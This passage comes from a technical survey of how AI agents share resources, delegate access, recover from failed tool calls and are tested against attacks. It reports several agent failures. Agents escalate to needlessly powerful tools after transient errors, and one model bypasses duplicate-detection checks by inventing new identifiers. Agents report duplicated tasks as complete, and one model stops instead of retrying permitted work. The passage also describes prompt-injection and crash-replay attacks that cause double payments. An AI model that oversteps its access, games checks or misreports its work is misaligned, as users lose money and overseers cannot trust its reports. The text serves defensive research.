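A scheduler can enforce its rule whatever the agents do. Agents that share files or locks without a scheduler have to coordinate among themselves, and models from 2025 were bad at it. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested them on the Dining Philosophers, a classic deadlock problem. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds, or wait.

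When all five agents were copies of the same model, chose their actions simultaneously and couldn't exchange messages, the results were:

| Model | Runs | Runs that deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% |
| Random choices | 30 | 13.3% |

No model did better than random choice, and with so few runs, GPT-5.2's result is statistically indistinguishable from it. Identical agents in identical positions tend to reason to the same move, while agents choosing at random rarely all do the same thing. If every agent takes its left fork first, all the forks are gone and nobody can eat.

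Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had done worst:

| Change | Runs | Runs that deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each action | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Ordering rule | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |

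Under the ordering rule, even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents took the left. This rule produced the most meals and added only a paragraph to the prompt, but it shared the meals less evenly than three rounds of messages, which required four to five times as many model calls. One round of messages probably failed because the agents announced their plans but could not revise them. Letting agents remember the last three or five steps made no measurable difference either.

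Making the agents take turns eliminated deadlocks for three of the five models, but Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 60% of runs and Grok 4.1 in 25%. Most of these failures happened because the agents kept waiting until the 30 steps ran out, which the benchmark also counts as deadlock.

These results are better evidence about the rules than about what current models can do. All five models are now about a year old or older, and the changes to the rules were tested mainly on one of them. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is also compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16%. The benchmark counts a run as deadlocked as soon as all the forks are taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. Gemini's deadlock rate fell to 10% with ten agents instead of five, because ten agents are less likely to all hold exactly one fork at the same moment.

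Teams whose agents share exclusive resources should give them an explicit order in which to take those resources. Ideally, the software that manages the resources should enforce that order, because an agent may break an order set only in its prompt, either by mistake or by following an injected instruction.

### Limits that several agents share

A limit on money or purchases is also a shared resource. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that may buy one item. It delegates the job to two purchasing agents and allows each one purchase. Each stays within its own limit, but together they buy two items.

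Giving the agents a common counter isn't enough if checking it and changing it are separate steps:

1. The first agent checks the counter and sees that one purchase remains.
2. The second agent checks it and sees the same.
3. Both agents buy the item, and both then reduce the counter.

The system therefore has to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. The first agent's request then reserves the only purchase, and the system refuses the second agent's request. If the first agent cancels before it orders anything, the system can release the reservation. If nobody knows whether its order went through, the system has to keep the reservation until somebody finds out.

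A team can avoid the common counter by dividing the limit in advance, but then some tasks fail unnecessarily. Suppose two agents share a budget of $100. If each gets $50, neither can make a $60 purchase, even when the other has spent nothing, whereas a common counter would let one of them make it. Fixed shares make more sense when the agents can't reach the counter reliably or when one agent might use up the whole limit.

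### Delegation that can only narrow access

An agent that hands work to a sub-agent should be able to pass on some of its access, but never more than it has. In the release task, the main agent could give a sub-agent permission to run the tests but not to publish. An attacker who hijacked the sub-agent then couldn't use the sub-agent's credentials to post a release note.

Cryptography can keep access from growing as agents delegate to sub-agents. One of the systems that Zhou and Zhang survey uses macaroons, which are tokens that carry a list of restrictions. A sub-agent that receives one can add restrictions before passing it on, but it can't remove existing ones because the token's signature depends on them. The signature doesn't ensure that the restrictions are suitable. Somebody still has to choose them, and in some systems a language model does that.

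Narrowing each agent's access token doesn't limit how much the agents use in total. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that can edit its own code and create successors. It may spend 100 units and run one process at a time. If it creates two successors that each inherit these limits, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes at once, although neither has more access than the original.

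Their solution is to divide the grant instead of copying it. If the original agent had a budget of b and has spent s, its successors' budgets must satisfy

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b − s

An agent that has spent 30 of its 100 units can pass on a total of 70 to its successors. A permission that only one agent may hold goes to at most one of them. The system ends the old agent's authority and starts its successors' in a single step, so that a crash can't leave the old agent and its successors active together. Restoring an earlier version of the agent doesn't restore the money that version had.

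Zhu and Wang tested an implementation on 32 decisions, and it gave the intended answer each time. They wrote the cases themselves, so the test shows that the program follows its rules, but not how often real agents would face such cases. The method relies on a trusted ledger that records every successor. If an agent could start an unregistered copy with a working credential, the method would not count what that copy used.

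### Permissions that arrive with a machine

Some resources give an agent new permissions. Suppose the team's cluster is full and the release agent rents a cloud machine with eight GPUs. Cloud machines often carry a *service identity*, an account that programs on the machine can use to reach other services. If that identity can change everything in the team's storage, the agent can too, even though it asked only for computing power.

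With existing cloud controls, a team can let an agent rent machines but restrict it to giving them a role with very little access. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that Amazon Web Services has separate permissions for starting a machine and for attaching a particular role to it. Google Cloud similarly requires permission to use a service account before someone can attach it to a resource.

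That doesn't cover everything an agent might acquire, such as an account with another company or a remote agent that works for it. A spending limit doesn't help much either. Zhu and Wang give three examples of what it can miss:

- An agent has $20 for one isolated machine with read-only access. The price and the order are correct, but the machine arrives with an administrator's credential.
- An agent may have one active worker. It signs up under four names and gets four free ones, so it spends nothing.
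- An agent buys a service and gets a refund, but the credential that came with the service still works.

They propose a check between delivery and use. A *broker*, a trusted program between the agent and the provider, handles each acquisition:

1. The agent proposes the purchase or sign-up, and the broker reserves the money or quota it needs.
2. The broker places the order.
3. When the resource arrives, the broker keeps it and its credentials in quarantine, where the agent can't use them.
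4. The broker asks the provider what the resource can actually do, and doesn't rely on what the agent ordered.
5. It checks those abilities together with everything else the agent already has. If the result is within the agent's limits, the broker activates the resource.

After activation, the agent gets only a reference to the resource, not the credential. Every later use goes through the broker, which rechecks that the authorisation is current. If the provider's information is missing or unclear and the broker can't establish a safe upper limit on what the resource can do, the resource stays in quarantine.

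In tests, the method accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang also connected it to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases ran, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. The researchers had again written these cases in advance.

Getting the information is the harder problem in practice. When Zhu and Wang audited 32 units of material from five sources, no single unit supplied everything the check requires. A strict broker would therefore keep many legitimate resources in quarantine, possibly while the team pays for them. For ordinary cloud machines, restricting the roles an agent may attach is simpler. The full check is more useful for agents that open accounts or buy from several providers.

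### What idle compute costs and what a cap contains

When an agent holds a GPU it isn't using, it immediately keeps others from working, whereas an unused permission does no harm until somebody misuses it. In the earlier example of the release task, the agent spends two hours reading, six hours testing and six minutes publishing. If it holds its eight GPUs from start to end, it ties up 64.8 GPU-hours but uses only 48, all in testing. The 16.8 idle GPU-hours would have been enough for both of the one-hour jobs that deadlocked at the start of this section.

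The agent should therefore request all eight GPUs together, but only when the tests are ready to run, and return them as soon as the tests end. This doesn't bring back the risk of deadlock, provided the agent holds no exclusive resources while it waits. The cluster may be full when the agent makes its request, but its notes on the issues and the code will still be useful when the GPUs become free.

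A compute cap limits waste and some kinds of harm. It needs to restrict both the number of GPUs an agent uses at once, to protect other users, and its total GPU-hours, to control the bill. An agent limited only to eight GPUs at once could still use 192 GPU-hours a day, and one limited only to 48 GPU-hours could take over an entire 12-GPU cluster for four hours.

With both limits, a faulty agent that keeps restarting its tests will eventually stop, and a hijacked one can't mine cryptocurrency for weeks. The cap also limits how many copies of a model an agent could run on the team's machines. Zhu and Wang note that public evaluations of whether AI systems could replicate themselves treat acquiring computing power as one component of that ability.

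But a cap on GPUs does almost nothing against harm that needs little computing. Publishing or deleting the private repository takes seconds and no GPU. The cap is also easy to get around if it applies to each agent separately or only to the team's own cluster. It should cover the whole task, so that sub-agents share one allowance and rented machines count towards it.

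## Handling a refusal or failure partway through a task

A task can fail partway through even when nobody refuses the agent anything. Suppose the release agent gets all four permissions and all eight GPUs it asked for. It starts the tests and, to save time, writes and publishes the release note while they run. Some hours later the tests fail, and customers are reading about a version that doesn't work.

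All-or-nothing allocation ensures that an agent receives its permissions together, but not that its actions take effect together. Database designers handle the second problem with a *transaction*, a group of changes that either all happen or all don't. An agent that receives every permission at once can still leave a release half finished, and a team that grants permissions one step at a time can still hold back the release note until the tests pass.

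Agents often cause harm when they try to recover from half-finished work. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write blocks of code to operate simulated apps, such as a shop. If a block adds an item to a cart, creates an address and then hits an error while placing the order, the first two changes have already happened. The agent sees only the error and rewrites the block. After 70.6% of the 1,897 failed blocks, the agent issued the same changes again.

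The researchers replayed a random sample of 200 failures. In 143, they could confirm that some changes had taken effect and could judge what the agent did next. They estimate that 24.6% of agents' attempts to recover in such cases did harm. Two-thirds of the harmful attempts repeated an action, and the rest deleted the user's data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. The damage always remained at the end of the run. The estimate is rough because most of the cases come from the shopping app and from older models, and because a wrong order can also be an ordinary planning error.

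### Making effects take hold together

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, bring transactions to agents' tools. Their running example is an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, and then emails a confirmation. If the flight falls through, the traveller doesn't want the hotel, and certainly doesn't want the email. Atomix sits between the agent and its tools and handles the trip in four steps:

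1. *Record.* As the agent calls tools, Atomix records what each call reads and what it changes.
2. *Close the set.* When no calls are outstanding, the program that runs the agent declares the set complete. A late addition aborts the transaction.
3. *Wait.* Atomix holds the transaction until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. *Commit or abort.* Atomix makes all the effects final, or undoes and discards them.

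The third step matters when several agents work on the same booking. Each transaction has a number e that gives its place in the order, and each resource r has a marker f(r). The marker may rise to e only when every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. A transaction can commit when

f(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 covers a flight and a hotel, and transaction 5 is still changing the same hotel reservation. The hotel's marker can't rise above 5, so transaction 7 waits, while a transaction for a different hotel goes ahead. If transaction 5 then changes something that transaction 7 has already read, transaction 7 aborts and restarts from the new state.

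What Atomix does with an effect depends on whether anyone can undo or postpone it. The original example has no deferrable step, so this table adds a local itinerary file:

| Effect | Example | When it happens | If the trip falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving the hotel | Immediately | Atomix cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Deferrable | Saving the itinerary file | At commit | Atomix discards the pending change |
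| Irreversible | Sending the email | At commit | Atomix never sends it |

When the agent tries to send the email, a reply tells it that the message is queued, and the agent carries on. But the hotel sees the reservation at once, as does anyone else who looks before Atomix cancels it, because undoing an effect afterwards (*compensation*) doesn't hide it in the meantime.

In the release task, publishing would be an irreversible effect that Atomix holds until commit. That alone wouldn't have prevented the bad release, because Atomix counts a test run that reports a failure as a successful tool call. The team would have to add a condition that the tests passed, which Atomix would check just before committing.

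### How well Atomix recovers

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on the retail tasks of τ-bench, a simulated customer service benchmark, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and 30 tasks per setting. In the harshest setting, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. A task counted as a clean success only if it left no duplicates or other unwanted leftovers. In a separate test, they set up 500 workflows that should have been aborted before an email went out, and counted the emails that were sent anyway.

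| Method | Clean successes | Invalid emails sent |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 of 500 |
| Restore a saved state and run again (checkpoint replay) | 53% | 200 of 500 |
| Undo completed steps after a failure | 7% | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 of 500 |

Four other methods finished 3–7% of the tasks cleanly. Atomix cleanly finished one more task out of 30 than checkpoint replay, which is a statistical tie, and the two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each at a 10% fault rate. They differ in the email test because checkpoint replay restores the agent's memory but not the outside world, so rerunning a step can send the same email again.

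With no faults, the agent finished only six of ten tasks, so 57% is probably near the limit of what GPT-4.1 could do. Atomix's large lead over the other methods depends on how the faults arrive. When they came in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%, the agent finished 60% of tasks without protection and 67% with Atomix.

Atomix let no invalid emails through, but this depended on the email tool being labeled correctly. When the researchers gave the tool the wrong label, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Two other methods also let none through, after the researchers had connected each to the email tool by hand.

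### Why no outside layer can guarantee it

Atomix can hold back one irreversible effect until everything else is ready, but with two, it can't guarantee that either both happen or neither does. Suppose the release team also wants to email its customers when the note appears. At commit, Atomix publishes the note and then sends the email. If the mail server stays down, the note is public but the email is never sent. If Atomix sent the email first, publishing the note could fail after customers had already been emailed.

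To close this gap, each service would have to guarantee that it can carry out its action, hold the action ready, and act only after the other has given the same guarantee. Some databases work this way, but mail servers and ordinary web services don't, and software that calls them can't add the capability from outside. Mohammadi and colleagues found no way around this limit. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects happened and which failed, so that a person can resolve the failure. A team can also avoid the problem by putting fewer irreversible steps in one task, for example by publishing the note and sending the email later as a separate task.

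### When nobody knows whether it happened

Atomix's advantage was largest when a tool acted but its reply was lost. The agent sees only a timeout, which could also mean that the request never reached the service or is still on its way. Retrying is right if the request never reached the service, but causes a duplicate in the other two cases.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents handle lost replies, delayed requests and double delivery in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When a reply was lost, six frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, checked whether the action had happened before trying again, and duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, the same check found nothing, so they sent the request again and produced a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network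 delivered a single request twice, the action was duplicated in 74% of runs, and the agent had no error to react to.

Li proves that better reasoning can't fix the case of the delayed request. The proof compares two situations that begin with the same timeout. In one, the service never carries out the request. In the other, it does so after a delay δ. Until then, the agent sees the same thing in both. To finish the task in the first situation, the agent has to resend the request within some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the time an effect takes to become visible, the agent will also resend the request in the second situation, and the service will carry out the action twice.

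Waiting helps only if somebody knows the longest possible delay, and few services publish one. The standard remedy is a stable request identifier, usually called an *idempotency key*. The client attaches the same identifier to every attempt at an operation, and the service carries out each identifier at most once and returns the original result to any repeat. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, Li found:

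| Method | Action happened exactly once | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Agent left to itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait five minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Identifiers accepted on every write | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Offering identifiers everywhere cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4% across all the faults that can cause duplicates. Agents used the identifiers in 98% of runs without special instruction.

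Many services don't offer identifiers for recognising repeated requests, or don't require them. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) describes a checkout protocol whose ordinary web interface requires an identifier but whose MCP version leaves it optional, so an agent can submit a valid payment that nobody can recognise as a repeat. Identifiers also expire after a while. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that neither an expired identifier nor a query that finds no trace of the action makes it safe to try again.

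Some operations need no identifier because repeating them changes nothing. If the release page has an operation that sets the note for version 2.4 to a given text, the agent can safely call it twice. Repeating an operation that adds a new post could create a duplicate, so a developer who has the choice should give the agent the one that sets the text.

### Why a replanning agent gets past duplicate detection

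When an ordinary program retries a request, it sends the same request again with the same identifier. Zhou and Zhang note that after a timeout an agent may instead change the arguments, split the request in two or switch to another tool, and the service then cannot detect that the new request is a retry.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how an attacker could exploit this. A user asks an agent to pay Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank transfers the money. The agent then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls, and the service sends back a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's software restores the state from before the payment, the agent makes up a new reference number, and the bank pays Bob another $500. In tests with the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all ten runs with a restore and in none of the ten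 runs without one.

Asking the model to keep track of its own identifiers may not be enough. Trofimov and Novikov tried this in a pilot on 17 of their failures, using one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. Harm didn't fall measurably, because the model gave repeated operations new identifiers. In three cases the system reported a conflict with completed work, and each time the model bypassed it by choosing another identifier. The frontier models Li tested did far better, but they were usually repeating a single call rather than rewriting a block of code. Both of their retries with a changed identifier still produced duplicates, while none of the 432 that kept the original did.

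The surrounding software could instead detect repeats by comparing the contents of requests. Trofimov and Novikov calculated that this would have caught every harmful change in 14–18 of their 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strictly the contents had to match. But it would also have flagged changes that the task required in 30 cases. For example, if an agent empties a cart and then adds the same product again, the second request is a new action even though it looks identical to the first.

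It is better for the host to assign the identifier when a person approves the action. If a person approves "publish the note for version 2.4", the host can attach that decision's identifier to every attempt, however the agent words it. Li recommends much the same, with the host replacing any identifier that the model makes up for a retry. This still fails if the agent switches to a different service, which has no record of the identifier.

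### Keeping one approval to one effect

Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, treat a retry as a question of permission. If a user approves one reimbursement email and the reply from the mail service gets lost, a second attempt would need a second approval, because the first may already have been used. Their system, AID-Guard, follows three rules:

- Just before the action, it checks the exact request against what the user approved, and checks that the state of the service still fits the approval.
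- While the outcome is unknown, it keeps the approval reserved and issues no replacement.
- It frees the approval, or passes it to a single replacement request, only when the service confirms that the original had no effect and has blocked it from taking effect later.

The last condition deals with the delayed request in Li's proof. Once the service guarantees that it will reject the original request if it ever arrives, the agent no longer has to guess how long to wait.

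Tong and colleagues tested these rules against the payment company Stripe, in its test mode, and the email service Resend. All 210 main Stripe trials came out as they had specified in advance. In further trials, they cancelled a payment and then sent one replacement, crashed the system between those two steps, and ran a cancellation and a confirmation at the same time. None of these trials produced a duplicate. The cancellation won all 30 races, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the confirmation comes first.

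Tong and colleagues also let an attacker take complete control of the agent and submit 44 harmful actions from the AgentDojo benchmark. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed 44 matching legitimate actions. But it also reduced the number of legitimate tasks the agent finished, from 41 of 48 to 20 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 42 to 25 with Qwen3 Max. The main reason was that the agent called approved functions with arguments that didn't exactly match the approval. When the researchers loosened the rule to allow a range of arguments and up to three uses, DeepSeek finished 22 tasks and Qwen finished 26, compared with 12 and 17 under the strict rule in the same round of tests. No attack succeeded in either case.

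With the AID-Guard prototype, a normal action took about 6.8 seconds, compared with 2.9 without it, and recovery from a lost reply took about ten. A bigger obstacle is that the service must recognise repeated requests, report final outcomes, and ensure that cancelled actions stay cancelled. Resend stores identifiers for only 24 hours, so its protection against repeats lasts no longer than that. If a service does none of this, AID-Guard keeps the approval reserved until a person finds out what happened. The design is therefore most suitable for irreversible payments and messages.

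### What agents do when a tool fails

An agent may also respond to a tool's failure by switching to a more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* measured this with a benchmark, ToolPrivBench. In one of its 544 scenarios, an agent has to change an employee's manager in the company's records. It has three ordinary tools that go through the usual checks and three more powerful ones, such as one that writes straight to the database. Any of the six can do the job, but the first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary error, such as a server under maintenance.

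Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool while an ordinary one remained untried in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tool failures caused much of this behavior. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in five scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

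Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce its use of needlessly powerful tools. In one small model, the training cut the score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the use of these tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. That makes sense, because the requests are harmless and the agent is authorised to use every tool. Training the model specifically to avoid needlessly powerful tools worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate of using them down to 27%.

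A cheaper idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a label to every tool description in ToolPrivBench, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran all the scenarios on eight models in October. They compared the labels with a written instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the pattern:

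| What the agent got | Powerful tool before trying all ordinary ones | Powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels alone halved early escalation, but mostly by delaying it. The agent tried each ordinary tool once, saw three errors, and then used a powerful one, although any ordinary tool would have worked on the second try. With both the labels and the instruction, it more often retried an ordinary tool instead. The share of scenarios finished without a powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models. Total completion fell slightly on some models, from 96.0% to 90.4% on this one. Labels in the same format that gave only a tool's response time didn't reduce escalation on any model, so the agents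 were responding to the labels' content.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It rarely escalated, but it finished only 19.9% of scenarios because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The instruction raised its completion rate to 32.0%. Stopping would have been the right response to a real refusal, but these errors were temporary.

These models are older than the current best ones, and nothing in the experiment enforced the labels, so an agent could ignore them. An agent could also follow wrong labels. When Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, the labels kept most of their effect on both models they tested this way, which suggests that an attacker who can edit tool descriptions could steer the agent. The labels have to come from a source the attacker can't change, and it is better to remove a tool that the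 task never needs than to label it.

### Designing a refusal

An agent that gets only "error 403" has to guess whether to wait, ask or look for another way in, and some guess badly. A good refusal states the reason and offers a permitted alternative. The agent, or the system around it, then releases whatever is no longer useful, and stops or hands over to a person if no permitted route remains. What this means in practice depends on what went wrong:

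| Situation | What the message should include | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary fault, nothing changed | That the request had no effect, and when to try again | Same tool, same identifier |
| Outcome unknown | That the action may have happened | A status check, with no repeat until the outcome is clear |
| Approval missing | Who can approve, and how to ask | One request, with scarce resources returned during the wait |
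| Forbidden for this task | The rule, and any permitted alternative | The alternative, or a stop |

Kravchenko and colleagues removed the remedies from APPA's refusals and found that offering an alternative matters a great deal for availability. If the team denies the release agent access to the private repository, the refusal could include the option of a draft based only on the public issues. The reason given should name the rule without describing what it protects, since mentioning an unannounced product would leak it. If the agent instead asks a person for more access, Zhou and Zhang want the request to explain what that access would allow and whether a less intrusive option exists.

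Without the repository, the release agent has no use for the GPUs, so it should return them immediately. But an agent should keep any access it needs for cleanup until the cleanup ends. For example, an agent that has reserved a hotel can't cancel the reservation if the system withdraws its booking permission as soon as something goes wrong. Cleanup access should cover only what the task created. In three of Trofimov and Novikov's harmful recoveries, the agent emptied a shopping cart that the user had filled before the task began.

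Handing over to a person can work well when an agent can't tell whether an action happened. In Li's experiment, frontier models asked the human operator about such actions in 87% of runs, and duplicated them less often (13%) than actions they could check themselves (28–31%). Reassuring messages can make models ask less and duplicate more. When a safety layer included a notice that it would check before any retry, GPT-6 Sol asked for help in 3% of runs with delayed requests instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer's check couldn't detect a delayed request either. Li's operator always knew the truth and answered within 15 simulated minutes, but most teams can't guarantee that at night.

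The person who takes over needs an accurate account of what happened, and the agent is a poor source for it. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete. The account should come from the host's and services' records, and it should list separately what took effect, what didn't, and what is still unknown. For the release task, the team lead might learn from it that the tests failed, the note is unpublished and the GPUs are free again, but that an email to customers timed out and may have been sent.

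## Measuring task completion and containment together

A security score can rise because a system has become worse at its job. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Halil Burak Noyan trained a small language model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needs, and tested it on 100 task descriptions from an invented company. The security score was the share of risk each method removed compared with granting all 15, with high-risk permissions counting three times as much as low-risk ones:

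| What each task gets | Risk removed | Tasks missing a permission they need |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Everything its department may use | 27.9% | 2% |
| What the model predicts | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both of these allow | 84.4% | 23% |

Adding the department's limits to the model's predictions raised the score by 0.2 points. The whole gain came from two tasks that lost a permission they needed. Noyan did not run an agent, so the last column shows the number of tasks in which an agent would have had to ask for more access or fail.

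Working agents show the same conflict between safety and task completion. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) pairs suspicious tasks with legitimate counterparts. GPT 6 Astra and GPT 6.1 Sol both scored 99.1% for safety, but finished only 84.2% and 88.4% of the legitimate tasks, respectively. Four Seed models finished 90.6–95.7% of the legitimate tasks, but took prohibited actions in 16.8–37.3% of the suspicious runs. Choosing a model by only one of these measures would lead to the wrong choice for some purposes.

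### What to report together

Completion and containment are each easy to achieve alone, so a fair comparison needs several measures from the same runs:

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Legitimate completion | Share of legitimate tasks finished correctly, with and without an attack present |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of necessary, permitted requests that the system refused |
| Waiting time | Time per task that the agent spent waiting for approvals or resources |
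| Approvals per task | Number of questions that a person had to answer |
| Attack success | Share of attempted attacks that achieved their goal |
| Reach | Operations the grant allows, weighted by risk if possible |
| Elevated access over time | Σ w·t, where w is a permission's risk weight and t is how long the agent held it |

The last sum covers only permissions above the agent's baseline. Unlike reach, it accounts for how long the agent holds each permission. If permission to publish has a weight of 3, it adds 24.3 weighted hours when the release agent holds it for the whole 8.1-hour task, but only 0.3 when the agent holds it for the six minutes of publishing.

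Waiting time is easy to mismeasure because unfinished tasks have no finishing time. If a test drops them from the average, a system that refuses all the slow tasks will look fast. A safer measure is the share of all tasks finished by fixed deadlines, such as an hour and a day.

Approvals need similar care. Besides the tasks that an agent finishes with no approvals, Kolluri and colleagues report the share it finishes with at most one, at most two, and so on, up to no limit. This shows whether a high completion rate depends on someone sitting at the screen. But fewer questions don't necessarily mean better control, as Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found in a study of 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked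 for:

| Who decides | Excessive actions blocked | Questions | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model, which passes doubtful actions to the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Standing rules that the person wrote first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Completion of the necessary actions stayed high in all three groups. The standing rules did badly mainly because people chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan assigned the later recruits only to the standing-rules group, so assignment wasn't fully random. The gap between standing rules and the model's review could also be due to chance. Judged only by the number of questions people were asked, the standing rules would still have looked clearly better than approving every action.

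### Progent's results on AgentDojo

Many of the attack figures in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated workplaces. Its first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, and 27 attacks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker.

Ordinary code compares the state of the workplace before and after the run to check whether the agent did its task and whether the attacker got what they wanted. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They report how often the agent finished tasks without an attack, how often it finished them correctly under attack, and how often attacks reached their goal.

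*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses AgentDojo to test a system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule can restrict a call's details as well as the tool, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have tampered with. The model may propose changes as tool results come in. A solver then checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect immediately.

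In the latest version of the paper, GPT-4o wrote the rules, and attacks on agents running three different models succeeded this often:

| Agent's model | No defence | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

Readers should check the middle column before comparing these figures with another system's. Most of the 38.9-point improvement with GPT-4o was possible only because GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was so easy to hijack. With Claude Sonnet 4, the largest possible improvement was 6.8 points.

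Security also depends on who approves the rules. Shi and colleagues assumed a careless user who approves every expansion of the rules, so the 1.0% is more impressive. When a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the changes were expansions, so this reviewer would have had fairly little to do.

Completion is harder to assess because Shi and colleagues say it was maintained but show it only in a chart. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives percentages from a later test of Progent with hand-written rules and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Under attack, the agent finished 88.5% of the office cases and 59.7% of the banking cases, and no attack succeeded. In Muruaga's own runs without a defence, the figures were 96.2% and 68.8%. The two set-ups differed somewhat, but the results suggest that Progent lowered completion by about eight or nine percentage points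 with this newer model. Many teams would accept that reduction for an agent that handles payments, but perhaps not for one that sorts a calendar.

### When no attack succeeds

An attack success rate of zero can mean that the defence works, that the model resisted on its own, or that the attack was poor. In *Agenra* (2026), none of 18 attacks on GitHub tasks succeeded with or without the new guard. One model didn't reach the attack in six of the 18 cases. *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that, without any defence, two current models resisted every AgentDojo banking attack in a sample of 20. The strict list of allowed payments that it tested therefore had no successful attacks to prevent, but it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which cut completion of ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%.

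An agent that behaves well in a test may still have the access to do harm, and it might use that access if given a different prompt or run on a later model. Muruaga cites a competition in which prompt injections succeeded against all 13 frontier models, at rates of 0.5–8.5%. Zhou and Zhang therefore want benchmarks to record the unauthorised effects that remain possible as well as those that occur.

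One way to do this is to stop relying on the model to misbehave. Muruaga built a system that remembers what an agent has done in a session and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. To test it, a program inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, in 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo. The results were:

| Type of attack | Succeeded without the system | Succeeded with it |
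|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Deleting or removing things | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Changing records or making bookings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

In most of the attacks that still worked, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event. The protection lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points on average, or by 8.6 when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions. Muruaga acknowledges that a real attacker could do more harm than one inserted call would, for example by mixing harmful steps with legitimate ones.

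Even this method tests only the rules that somebody wrote. On another benchmark, the system stopped all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one forbidden combination from its list, 39.9% of the attempts succeeded. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this risk, because the program gives the same answer every time.

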